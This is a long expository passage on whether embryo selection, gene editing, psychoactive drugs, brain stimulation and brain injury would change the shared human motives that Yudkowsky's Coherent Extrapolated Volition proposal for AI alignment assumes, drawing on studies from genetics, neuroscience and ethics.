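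Starting from a human brain also guarantees only human motives, which include cruelty and ambition. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that only 20 percent of people are kind in the way that CEV needs. Making the others more intelligent would not make them kinder, but it would make them better at getting what they want. Some might build a dangerous AI sooner. The plan therefore depends on who is enhanced and what they choose to work on, as well as on their biology.

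### Whether learning changes basic aims

Readers of Dearnaley's posts objected that he had confused changes in terminal values, which are things people want for their own sake, with changes in instrumental values, which are things people want as a means to something else. In their view, learning should change only instrumental values. For example, someone who wants all humans to flourish but believes that members of another race are less than human may meet some of them, discover the mistake, and begin to care about them without changing that basic aim.

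On this view, a sensible person has no reason to let a terminal value change, and people would resist any technology that threatened to change one. A well-designed AI would protect people's terminal values from the start. One reader suggested that people may also have terminal values about how their other values should develop, so a society could keep changing its laws and customs without losing anything it cared about for its own sake.

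Dearnaley replied that human values do not divide neatly into ends and means. Evolution gave people many separate urges instead of one desire to survive and a set of plans for achieving it. Thirst feels like an end in itself, though it evolved as a means of staying alive. People also try to change what they want. Many pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic to make themselves less hungry. Many Christians want to become better Christians for its own sake, which includes changing their other desires.

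The objector's answer about Ozempic is convincing. People who take it give up some pleasure in eating for health or appearance, which they value more, and this is ordinary reasoning about means. The religious example is harder to dismiss, because the person's basic aim is to have different aims. CEV respects such wishes, so it cannot treat every change in motives as damage.

The objector proposed telling terminal values from instrumental ones by asking people why they want something until they say that they just do. But a mother might say that she just loves her children, or that loving them makes her life worth living, without being sure which is more basic. An AI that fixed people's terminal values in place would have to settle millions of such cases, and it might preserve a mistake forever. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that some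 changes in values are legitimate and that AI should allow those without causing illegitimate ones. That is a better goal than preventing all change, but the AI would need a standard for telling the two kinds of change apart.

### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides disagree partly because they have different amounts of change in mind. If researchers only slightly more able than the best of today's could make AI safe, new combinations of common gene variants might be enough, and these would leave the shared human design intact. Dearnaley is thinking of much larger changes. He expects that within a century of superintelligence it will be possible to turn a human being into something close to a paperclip maximizer. Each side could be right about the changes it has in mind, in which case the danger would be not knowing where to stop.

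Another question is whether intelligence can rise while motives stay the same. Many gene variants affect more than one trait, and some of those that raise intelligence might also affect temperament. Even with the same motives, a more intelligent person may follow an argument further and reach a conclusion that others find monstrous. It is not clear that supporters of CEV should count this against enhancement, since enhancement would carry out part of the extrapolation on real people. Unlike CEV, however, it would not allow the result to be rejected before anyone had to live with it.

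Finally, they differ over whether people would notice their values drifting in time to stop it. A small group of enhanced people would grow up among billions of unmodified ones, who could see how the group's behavior differed from their own and object. That comparison would be harder if almost everyone adopted the same change. Surveys could still record the drift, as they have recorded countries' values growing further apart since 1981. But people whose values have changed usually think the new ones are better, so they might read the survey results as evidence of progress.

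## How much genetic engineering would break the shared design

Genetic engineering would break the shared design if it left some people with a working complex mental mechanism that others lack. A single genetic change could do this while leaving most values alone, and human values could drift a long way without it happening. Disabling a shared complex mechanism or adding a new one would cause a break. Shifting a trait, even beyond the present human range, would not, unless the trait became so extreme that the mechanism stopped working.

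The number of altered genes is therefore a poor measure of damage to the shared design, because one edit can disable a mechanism that takes a thousand genes to build, while hundreds of edits may only make someone calmer.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can have a laboratory read the DNA of their embryos and rank them by polygenic score. The expected gain from choosing the top embryo instead of an average one is approximately

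gain = z(n) × √(R²/2)

in standard deviations of the trait. Here n is the number of embryos, and z(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The formula halves R² because embryos with the same parents vary only about half as much in their scores as unrelated people do.

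For 10 embryos, z(n) is 1.54. If the score explains 10 percent of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × √0.05, or about 0.34 standard deviations. For IQ, that would be about 5 points.

| Embryos | Score explains 2% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Published estimates differ mainly in how much the scores are assumed to explain. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) puts the gain from choosing the best of 10 embryos at 11.5 IQ points, which matches the last column. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) uses the scores available at the time and estimates a gain of about 2.5 points, or 0.17 standard deviations. It also examines large families with grown children, and in most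 of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

Small gains can look large when researchers express them as disease risk. Geneticists often model liability to a disease as a hidden bell curve, where people beyond some threshold become ill. Suppose 1 percent of people get the disease and a score explains 10 percent of the liability. Choosing the best of 10 embryos would cut the child's risk by two-thirds, to about 0.33 percent, but about 150 couples would have to do it to prevent one case. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found that parents would gain much less if they only discarded the embryos at highest risk. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What’s the use?*, a commentary on that work, concluded that such screening has few benefits.

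Predictions of behavior are even weaker. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* mentions scores for educational attainment and extraversion, but says that polygenic scores predict little and that sibling embryos differ little. The best score for educational attainment explains 12 to 16 percent of the variation between people. About half of its apparent effect disappears when researchers compare siblings, partly because parents' genes also influence the home they provide. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 embryos would then raise educational attainment by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Scores for personality traits explain a few percent at most, and there is no useful score for sympathy.

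Companies sell embryo screening, and some rank embryos by predicted IQ. One round of screening cannot break the shared design, because any of a couple's 10 embryos could have become their child without the test. But if everyone used screening, it could still change the design's settings quickly. Reich's group estimated that the average genetic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years. At 0.34 standard deviations per generation, parents would exceed that in three generations.

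### Repeated selection and the tame foxes

Selection has much larger effects when breeders repeat it. The best-known example is the Russian fox experiment, which Cochran and Harpending cited as evidence that behavior can evolve quickly. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in Novosibirsk in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, and he and his successors bred them for tameness alone (Trut 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*).

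When a fox pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. The researchers graded each fox at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the time Trut wrote, the researchers typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, and they kept human contact brief so that any change would come from the foxes' genes.

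In the sixth generation the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. At first 2 percent of the foxes were in this class, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut put the figure at 18 percent in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

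Breeders use a formula that makes this speed less surprising. A trait's average shifts in the next generation by the parents' advantage multiplied by the trait's heritability. If only the tamest 4.5 percent of males and 20 percent of females breed, the parents are about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than average. Trut's group swapped newborns and embryos between tame and fearful mothers, and estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes reacted to people. The expected change is 1.75 × 0.35, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Ten generations at that rate would bring the average fox to a level of tameness that only about one founder in a billion would have reached.

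The tame foxes seek out people, whereas their ancestors fled from them. Selection seems to have produced this change by altering the timing of mechanisms that all foxes have, without adding a new one. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but tame pups begin at nine weeks or later, so they have longer to bond with people. The normal rise in stress hormones also came later in the tame pups.

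Critics have since disputed what the experiment shows about domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes there, and some Canadian farm foxes had the white patches and floppy ears that later writers credited to Belyaev's selection. The critics also pointed out that chance can greatly change a small population. According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut disagreed and said that fewer than 10 percent of the fur-farm foxes had been relatively calm. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to the 2019 paper, argues that the paper's criteria for a domestication trait were too strict.

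This dispute is mostly about the foxes' ears, tails and coats. Lord and colleagues accepted that the tame foxes' behavior differs for genetic reasons, and attributed the speed of the change to relevant variants the founders already carried. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, favors the same explanation. If that explanation is right, the experiment is a better model for human enhancement than the popular story suggests, because people also vary a great deal in temperament and parents could select among existing variants.

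People could hardly copy Belyaev's method, which would take about 250 years and prevent more than nine in ten men from having children. Shulman and Bostrom considered a faster method, in which a laboratory makes eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combines them into new embryos, and selects again. Several generations of selection would then take a few years. Biologists have already bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells.

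### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing could move a trait just as far in one generation if the editors know which variants to change. The average person has 2p copies of a helpful variant, where p is its frequency, and an edited person can have two. If each copy adds an amount a to the trait, the edit adds 2(1 − p)a on average. Rare variants with large effects are the best targets. If p is 2 percent and each copy adds half a standard deviation, one edit adds almost a full standard deviation. If p is 50 percent and each copy adds a hundredth of a standard deviation, as is more typical for complex traits, it takes 100 edits to add a full standard deviation.

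Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated what such edits might do for health. They assumed that the variants geneticists have linked to each disease really cause it, and modeled changing up to ten per disease. In the model, lifetime risk fell from 10 to 0.2 percent for type 2 diabetes, from 6 to 0.1 percent for coronary artery disease, from 5 to under 0.6 percent for Alzheimer's disease, and from 1 to 0.1 percent for schizophrenia. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, because some rare variants are strongly protective.

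The fall for major depression was smaller, from 15 to 9 percent. On the hidden scale of liability, that is about 0.3 standard deviations, slightly less than the gain from choosing among 10 embryos with a score that explains 10 percent of the variance. Depression is probably a better guide than cholesterol to what editing could do to temperament, since most known variants that affect temperament are common and weak. Liability to schizophrenia fell by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the effect varies even among psychiatric conditions.

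Visscher and colleagues listed many reasons why real edits would achieve less. Geneticists have not yet distinguished most of the variants that cause common diseases from the harmless variants people tend to inherit with them. When the researchers assumed that the two most important of the ten variants for coronary disease had been misidentified as causal, the predicted reduction in risk fell from 32-fold to 9.5-fold. Variants also have several effects, so one that prevents a disease may promote another, and an embryo with very large changes might not survive.

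Shai Carmi, who had worked on both the Karavani and the Lencz studies, wrote a critical commentary with Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025). Their objection is a strong reason not to try this now, but it is weaker as a forecast because Visscher and colleagues were describing a time about 30 years away, when they think editors may be able to change tens or hundreds of causal variants.

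Even several hundred edits might leave people within the present range of human variation. If a trait follows a bell curve, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the average, so a handful of such people may be alive today. Reaching that level with typical variants would take roughly 600 edits. Visscher and colleagues suggested limiting editing to combinations that already occur in living people. By their estimate, one person in two billion has all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's disease. This limit on editing would prevent unprecedented bodies and minds, but it would still allow everyone to have a temperament that is now extremely rare.

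The same researchers warned that people with radically different psychologies "may develop very different values from those living today". For CEV, how evenly a change spreads matters as much as its size. If everyone became five standard deviations more competitive, people would differ from their ancestors but be no less similar to one another. If only half of them did, humanity would contain two groups that hardly overlapped on the trait, even though the shared design remained intact. Visscher and colleagues found a similar pattern in disease risk, where editing reduces inequality only after more than half the population has edited genomes.

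### Embryo editing and the law in 2026

Laboratories are a long way from making hundreds of edits. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, described two recent studies of base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge used it in human embryos to study a gene that controls early development. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia edited two other genes, one for cholesterol and one for a blood protein. Base editing caused much less damage to chromosomes than older methods, but both teams unintentionally altered some other genes. Some embryos were also mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells.

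Mosaicism, in which only some of a person's cells carry an edit, complicates any plan to use gene editing to change how a mind works. A person might have the edit in half of their brain cells but not in their eggs or sperm, or the reverse, so parents could not be sure what their child or grandchildren would inherit.

At least two American companies want to use embryo editing in the clinic. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes one, Origin Genomics in New York, which tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and names a second, Preventive in San Francisco. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, told NPR that she only wants to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, thinks the real business of such companies is improving babies.

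American law forbids making a baby from an edited embryo, and Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments of this kind. Tie hopes to persuade Congress to lift that ban. Hunt says 70 countries have laws that treat such editing as too dangerous. Despite such laws, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos to resist HIV, announced the birth of twin girls from them in 2018, and went to prison for three years.

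Bans may also weaken unevenly. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 percent of respondents in India favored editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. The researchers think countries might allow such editing for fear of falling behind those that do. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo told NPR that she worries about "genome-editing tourism", in which parents travel to wherever the rules are loosest. Differing national rules would make edited traits more likely to spread unequally.

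### Disabling a shared mechanism

Gene editors can break a gene more easily than they can improve one. He Jiankui, for example, aimed to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A more relevant case occurred naturally. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues studied children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. The children could feel touch, warmth and cold, but both copies of their SCN9A gene were faulty, so the nerves that signal pain did not work. They kept injuring themselves without noticing.

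Deliberately producing children who cannot feel pain would count as a break by the definition used here, since they would lack a working mechanism that most people have. But the shared design has always had a few such exceptions, and a few hundred edited children would hardly matter to it. If a fifth of humanity could not feel pain, calling pain part of a shared design would be misleading.

Sympathy is probably harder to disable. Geneticists know of no gene whose loss removes sympathy and leaves the rest of the mind intact, and most genes that affect the brain have several functions. A more likely route is many small edits that each weaken sympathy slightly. Those edits could leave the mechanism intact but very weak, as it seems to be in some psychopathic offenders. But someone who never felt sympathy for anything would have no working mechanism, whatever genes remained.

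Some edits would repair the shared design. If a faulty gene turned out to cause callousness in some people, correcting it in embryos, as in Dearnaley's thought experiment, would give the children machinery that others already have.

Disabled genes also tend not to spread far. When a mechanism fails only if both copies of a gene are faulty, as with SCN9A and pain, the child of an edited person and an unmodified partner has one working copy and feels pain normally. The mechanism is lost again only if two carriers have children together, and then each child has a one in four chance of lacking it.

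### Adding a mechanism

Genetic engineers could install 20 interdependent genes in one embryo, even if some are useless until the last one is in place. The car-engine argument against new machinery therefore applies to evolution but not to genetic engineering.

Adding one gene can sometimes give an animal a new ability. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs and colleagues gave mice a human gene for a light-sensitive pigment that mice lack. Some of the mice learned to distinguish colors that look identical to ordinary mice, although nobody had altered their brains to handle the new signals. The experiment worked because mice already had machinery for comparing signals from different light-sensitive cells. Giving an existing mechanism a new input is a smaller change than adding a new complex mechanism, but a larger one than adjusting a setting.

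A new emotional mechanism, such as the one Dearnaley's limit on dehumanizing enemies might require, would be much harder to add. Biologists can't yet list the genes that build any existing human emotion, so they can't yet design a new one. Most edits that parents might want, such as better health or memory, don't require a new emotional mechanism.

### How children would inherit an engineered package

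Suppose engineers give a person a new mechanism that depends on 20 genetic edits, with one copy of each, and one copy is enough. If the edits are on different chromosomes, or far apart on the same one, the person has a one-half chance of passing on each edit, independently of the others. If the other parent is unmodified, their child has a (1/2)²⁰ chance of inheriting all 20, or about one in a million, and will typically inherit ten. If the edits are close together on one chromosome, they are inherited as a unit, and the chance of inheriting all 20 is about one in two.

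| Parents | Child has the whole set if the edits are unlinked | Child has the whole set if the edits share one segment |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each edit; unmodified partner | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 2 |
| One copy of each edit in both parents | 1 in 315 | 3 in 4 |
| Two copies of each edit; unmodified partner | Certain | Certain |
| Two copies of each edit in both parents | Certain | Certain |

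Giving the first generation two copies of each edit only delays the problem. If they married unmodified people, all their children would have the mechanism, but with one copy of each edit. If those children also married unmodified people, the grandchildren would face the odds in the first row.

Suppose a million people carry one copy of each edit, and each has two children with an unmodified partner. If the edits are unlinked, about two of the two million children will have the complete mechanism. The rest will have fragments, which may do nothing, shift some trait slightly, or cause harm. If the edits share a segment, about a million children will have the mechanism, and the number of carriers will stay near a million in later generations as long as the mechanism neither helps nor hurts them.

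Recombination eventually splits even a segment. If this happens in 1 percent of cases per generation, half of the transmitted copies will still be intact after about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years. Engineers could slow this further by reversing the segment, which is how the ruff's supergene stays together. But linkage alone would produce two types within the same families rather than two separate peoples, so a brother might have the mechanism when his sister does not.

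To stay separate, two peoples would also have to marry mostly within their own groups. In a group where everyone has two copies of each edit, all the children inherit the mechanism, whether or not the edited genes are linked. But if 5 percent of the parents in each generation come from the unmodified population, the edited versions will fall to about 60 percent of gene copies after ten generations, and most people will lack at least one of 20 unlinked parts. If only 1 percent of the parents come from outside, the edited versions will still make up about 90 percent of copies by then.

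The remaining possibility is to repeat the engineering in every generation. Embryo screening would not be a reliable way to recover a set of unlinked genes, since only about one embryo in a million would have the whole set. Parents would have to edit their children again, which they could do only if they still wanted the mechanism, had access to a clinic, and were legally allowed to. Biologists have also built "gene drives" in mosquitoes, which copy themselves onto the matching chromosome so that nearly all offspring inherit them. A human gene drive might keep the set from dying out, but it would also spread the set through the rest of the population, and if it eventually reached everyone, humanity would share one design again.

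Sexual reproduction would break up a new mechanism within a few generations unless its genes were linked, the engineered people bred separately, or the engineering was repeated. But if someone ran CEV while the first generation was alive, the AI would still have to extrapolate those people, whether or not their grandchildren would be like them.

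## How much cognitive enhancement and brain modification would break it

Drugs, electrodes and injuries change an existing brain, so they can act within months or even minutes instead of taking a generation. Children do not inherit these changes, so sexual reproduction neither spreads them nor breaks them up. Today's drugs and devices mostly change the settings of mechanisms that everyone has, which leaves the shared design intact. Some brain injuries do break it by disabling a mechanism, but nothing yet adds a new one. The most likely way to add one would be to edit a software copy of a brain, and nobody can currently make such a copy.

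### Why changing one part may upset the others

Yudkowsky argued in January 2009 that the human brain has no dials to turn up. Each part evolved among other parts that behaved in a certain way, and it may fail if they behave differently. He illustrated this with Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome struggle with arithmetic and simple shapes, but they talk readily and are so sociable that as children they do not fear strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the cause is a change in proportions. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual but the frontal lobes are not, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, prevail too often. If he is right, enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes to increase intelligence could cause a similar imbalance.

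The next day, in *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky asked what it would take to give a man a female mind as well as a female body. His brain would need new maps of the body and new habits of movement, and if he were a judo expert, someone would have to rewrite his skill to fit his new body. Changing whom he found attractive would take a separate modification. Memory is harder still, because his memories depend on circuits that the change would remove. To recall her earlier life, the new woman would need both the old and new circuits and a way to switch between them, a design no human brain has ever had.

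A transgender woman replied that the example assumes gendered behavior is innate, and that people who believe this should show it for each behavior. If people learn much of their gendered behavior, fewer circuits would have to change. Yudkowsky was less sure about smaller changes. Adding one emotion might be much easier than changing sex, because the rest of the brain could stay as it is. It might also be harder, because billions of women show that a female brain works, and nobody has tested a brain with an extra emotion.

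One response is to make changes gradually and undo those that fail. Suppose an enhancement needs 20 matching changes, each with a 95 percent chance of working with the rest. If someone makes them all at once, the chance that all of them work is 36 percent. Someone who can test each change and reverse the failures will need about 21 attempts on average. But this depends on recognizing a failure. If half of the bad changes also alter the person's judgment so that she likes the result, she has about a 40 percent chance of keeping at least one bad change. Yudkowsky thought emotions especially dangerous to alter for this reason: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back."

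Gradual change also better preserves psychological continuity, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*. A racist who slowly learns to care about everyone passes through many closely connected stages, whereas a pill that had the same effect overnight would come closer to replacing him with someone else. This is a reason to prefer slow change, but it does not limit how much a person can slowly change.

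Another reason for caution is that natural selection would probably have already spread any simple change that made people more intelligent without drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, calls this Algernon's law and lists ways around it. For example, people today have enough food to support a brain that uses more energy than their ancestors could have supported. A change may also have failed to spread because it reduced the number of children people had, which need not be a problem now.

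The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that organisms are as fragile as a house of cards. They often have more than one way to do the same job, their parts are fairly independent, and many small genetic changes have no effect. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, Fabiano (2018) replied that evolution could protect organisms only against recurring dangers such as mutation and disease, which never included deliberate redesign. Yet brains can cope with some things that evolution never prepared them for. Many deaf people, for example, learn to understand speech through a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve with crude electrical signals. Finding out how far this adaptability extends to motives would require evidence about motives.

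### Drugs that change what people want

Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide some of that evidence. The disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which imitate it. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) examined 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking an agonist, 17 percent had a problem with gambling, sex, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7 percent of those who were not. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients and estimated that within five years about half of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a problem, compared with 12 percent of those who never had.

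Neither study assigned the drugs at random, but in the second, the behavior gradually faded in patients who stopped taking them, so a change in motives can be reversible. The drugs seem to strengthen a reward mechanism that everyone has. Patients often hide the behavior or play it down, so someone else may have to notice it.

Common antidepressants may affect personality as well as mood. Tang and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 240 depressed patients to paroxetine, a placebo or therapy. Patients on paroxetine became less neurotic and more extraverted than placebo patients whose depression had improved as much. Few people would object to this change, and many patients would say it made them more like themselves. It might count as progress under CEV's condition that we be "more the people we wished we were."

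Psychedelics might have more lasting effects, because people report that a single dose permanently changed their outlook. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) gave psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, to 52 volunteers. Those who had a full mystical experience scored higher afterwards on openness to new ideas and experiences, and their scores were still above the starting level more than a year later. Schmid and Liechti (2018) gave LSD to only 16 people and found no change in personality after a year.

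Studies of beliefs also conflict. *Psychedelics Alter Metaphysical Beliefs* (Timmermann et al., 2021) reports that people surveyed before and after psychedelic ceremonies moved away from the view that everything is physical, and that the shift was still present six months later. But Nayak and colleagues (2024) followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin and found little or no change in whether they believed in God or in a mind separate from the body. The participants did become more likely to attribute minds to other things, including animals and plants. That could matter a great deal to an extrapolation, because people who think insects can suffer may want a different future from people who don't. But it is a change of belief, which further learning could correct if it is wrong.

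In most of these studies, the participants had chosen to take a psychedelic and expected it to change them. Even in placebo-controlled trials, people can usually tell whether they have received psilocybin, so researchers cannot easily separate the drug's effect from that of the participants' expectations.

### Deep brain stimulation

Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in well over 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. The stimulators send electrical pulses through thin wires to a small region far below the cortex. Some case reports describe striking changes. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) treated a 59-year-old man for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder by stimulating a region involved in reward. Some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music he had never much cared for, and listened to nothing else. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran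 down, he went back to his old favorites.

We can't tell from such cases how often personality changes. Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed Parkinson's patients and their caregivers a year after the patients had surgery to implant a brain stimulator. Six of 27 patients thought their own personality had changed, and 10 of 23 caregivers thought the patient's had. Patients may overlook changes in themselves, or caregivers may mistake effects of the disease for effects of the device. Doctors also usually reduce the dose of dopamine drugs after surgery, and that reduction can itself alter behavior.

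Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble*, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists often repeated the claim that deep brain stimulation (DBS) causes personality changes, despite very little first-hand evidence. Pugh and colleagues (2021) replied that it may be impossible to separate the direct effects of the stimulation from a patient's reaction to sudden relief, and that a change can matter morally whatever caused it. The cause is still important to whether DBS alters the shared human design, because a patient who becomes bolder because he can walk again has the same motives in new circumstances.

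The effects of a device are easier to study when it can be switched off, but the patient may still have no good way to avoid them. Dutch doctors reported in 2004 that stimulation had made a man with Parkinson's disease manic and unable to manage his own affairs. Without it he could think clearly but was bedridden. While the stimulator was off, he decided to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

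### What brain implants can do in 2026

The implants that get the most attention today record brain signals and are not designed to change what a person wants. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads in the part of the cortex that controls movement. A computer learns which signals go with which intended movements, so a paralyzed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. In January 2026 the company reported that 21 people had joined its trials. Card and colleagues (2024) used 256 electrodes to turn a man's attempts to speak into text with about 97 percent accuracy, although a nerve disease had made his speech almost unintelligible.

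Benson-Tilsen estimated that an implant would need more than a million connections to make a major difference to problem-solving, about a thousand times as many as Neuralink's has. Electrodes also tend to kill nearby neurons, so simply adding more might do serious damage.

Altering motives takes far fewer connections. The wire that accidentally gave a man a taste for Johnny Cash had only a few contacts, and crude stimulation of a reward region can change what someone finds attractive. In February 2025 American regulators approved a Medtronic stimulator that adjusts itself to the brain activity it records, but it does so to treat the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. No available implant can give a person a chosen value, such as concern for future generations, and no one knows which pattern of brain activity it would have to produce.

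### Moral judgment after brain injury

Injuries can do more than adjust a trait by degrees. One closely studied kind is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes that helps to produce social emotions such as guilt and compassion. People with this damage usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 imaginary choices to six patients with this damage on both sides of the brain, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people.

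The groups answered most of the questions similarly but differed on whether to harm someone directly to save more people, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers will not find a group of hidden villagers. The six patients approved of such acts roughly twice as often as the others. They were no more likely to approve of direct harm for a selfish reason, so they had not simply stopped caring about morality.

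Later studies mostly agree. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine others, on patients with prefrontal damage, head injuries or a dementia that attacks the frontal lobes. A review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, adds that these patients decide faster and sweat less while considering the harm. They also tend to judge an action by its result and ignore the intention, so they may see little wrong in a failed poisoning. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and imagination, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, these patients were less willing than healthy people to approve of direct harm for the greater good.

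It is less clear what has changed in the prefrontal patients. Critics pointed out that some of the original dilemmas were poor tests. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* reports that Koenigs's group found the same effect when they reanalyzed only the suitable ones, but argues that a pattern of answers does not show that the patients believe in utilitarianism. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of newer methods, notes that the classic dilemmas cannot separate a concern for consequences from indifference to rules or a general readiness to act. The patients are also not consistently calculating. According to *The role of social cognition in decision making*, they reject unfair offers of money more often than other people do, even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

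The injury probably weakens a mechanism that normally makes people recoil from harming someone with their own hands. This is a break by the definition used here, but it affects too few people for the mechanism to stop being widely shared. The age at injury matters greatly. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that similar damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behavior, perhaps because people need the mechanism to learn moral rules.

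These patients also present a problem for CEV. They already know the relevant facts and can reason about them, so an extrapolation that only gave them more knowledge and faster thought might leave the difference in place. It would disappear only if they wanted their old reactions back, and some may see nothing wrong with the new ones.

### Cooperation that favors one's own group

If damage can weaken moral feelings, a future drug might strengthen them. Fabiano thinks the world may need such "deep moral enhancement" to avoid disasters such as nuclear war. But he considers moral dispositions unusually fragile, meaning that the results of deliberately changing them are likely to be further from what people expected than those of a similar change to memory or physical strength.

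Fabiano's main example is a drug that makes people more cooperative. The dangerous failures of cooperation are between nations and other large groups, but in experiments the people who cooperate most within their group are often the most hostile to outsiders. He also cites a model of human evolution by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis. In the model, people who were generous to everyone lost out, while groups whose members helped one another and fought outsiders did well. If the two tendencies evolved together, a drug that strengthened one might strengthen the other. Weakening group loyalty could also backfire, because most people with little of it care mainly about themselves, and people who cooperate equally with everyone are rare.

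The evolutionary argument is only suggestive, since two tendencies can evolve together and still depend on different brain circuits. Fabiano's more direct evidence comes from studies of oxytocin, a hormone researchers give as a nasal spray. De Dreu and colleagues (2011) found that Dutch men who had inhaled it favored people with Dutch names over people with Arab or German names. But Israel and colleagues (2012) found that oxytocin made people more generous both to their own group and to a larger group that included outsiders.

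Other famous oxytocin results have not held up well. Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment on trust with 677 men and found no overall effect. Lane and colleagues (2016) pooled all the oxytocin studies from their own laboratory, including unpublished ones, and the average effect was practically zero. So oxytocin research is equally weak evidence for Fabiano's warning and for the claim that a drug can make people more cooperative.

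Fabiano's argument about reversibility does not depend on oxytocin. He imagines a peaceful man who takes a pill to become less aggressive. Violence now seems even worse to him, so he takes another. Eventually he thinks no amount of happiness could make up for the world's violence, and that life on Earth is not worth having. Even if he stops after one pill, he may find that world poverty no longer outrages him. Before the pill, he would have thought this a terrible loss, but outrage now seems too close to violence for him to want it back.

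Evidence from patients suggests that Fabiano's trap is real but sometimes avoidable. People who gamble because of a dopamine agonist can stop taking it, and they often have relatives who want them to stop. The trap is most dangerous when a change is permanent or almost everyone makes it. Fabiano recommends limiting repeated enhancement, keeping a way to reverse it, and aiming for a balance of virtues instead of maximizing one disposition.

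### Added capability and changed motives

In an article published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Russell Blackford distinguishes between giving people greater abilities and changing what they want to use them for. He suggests that changing what people want may be the deeper change. For example, a change in sympathy could make a kind person cruel.

Motives can clearly change while abilities stay much the same, as in the prefrontal patients and the people on dopamine agonists. The plan to make people more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligent AI depends on a large gain in ability that leaves motives unchanged. There is hardly any evidence on whether this is possible, because no device has produced such a gain. Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closest when they stimulated the hippocampus of eight epilepsy patients with patterns based on the patients'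 own brain activity, which improved performance on memory tests by about 35 percent. They did not test whether the patients' values had changed.

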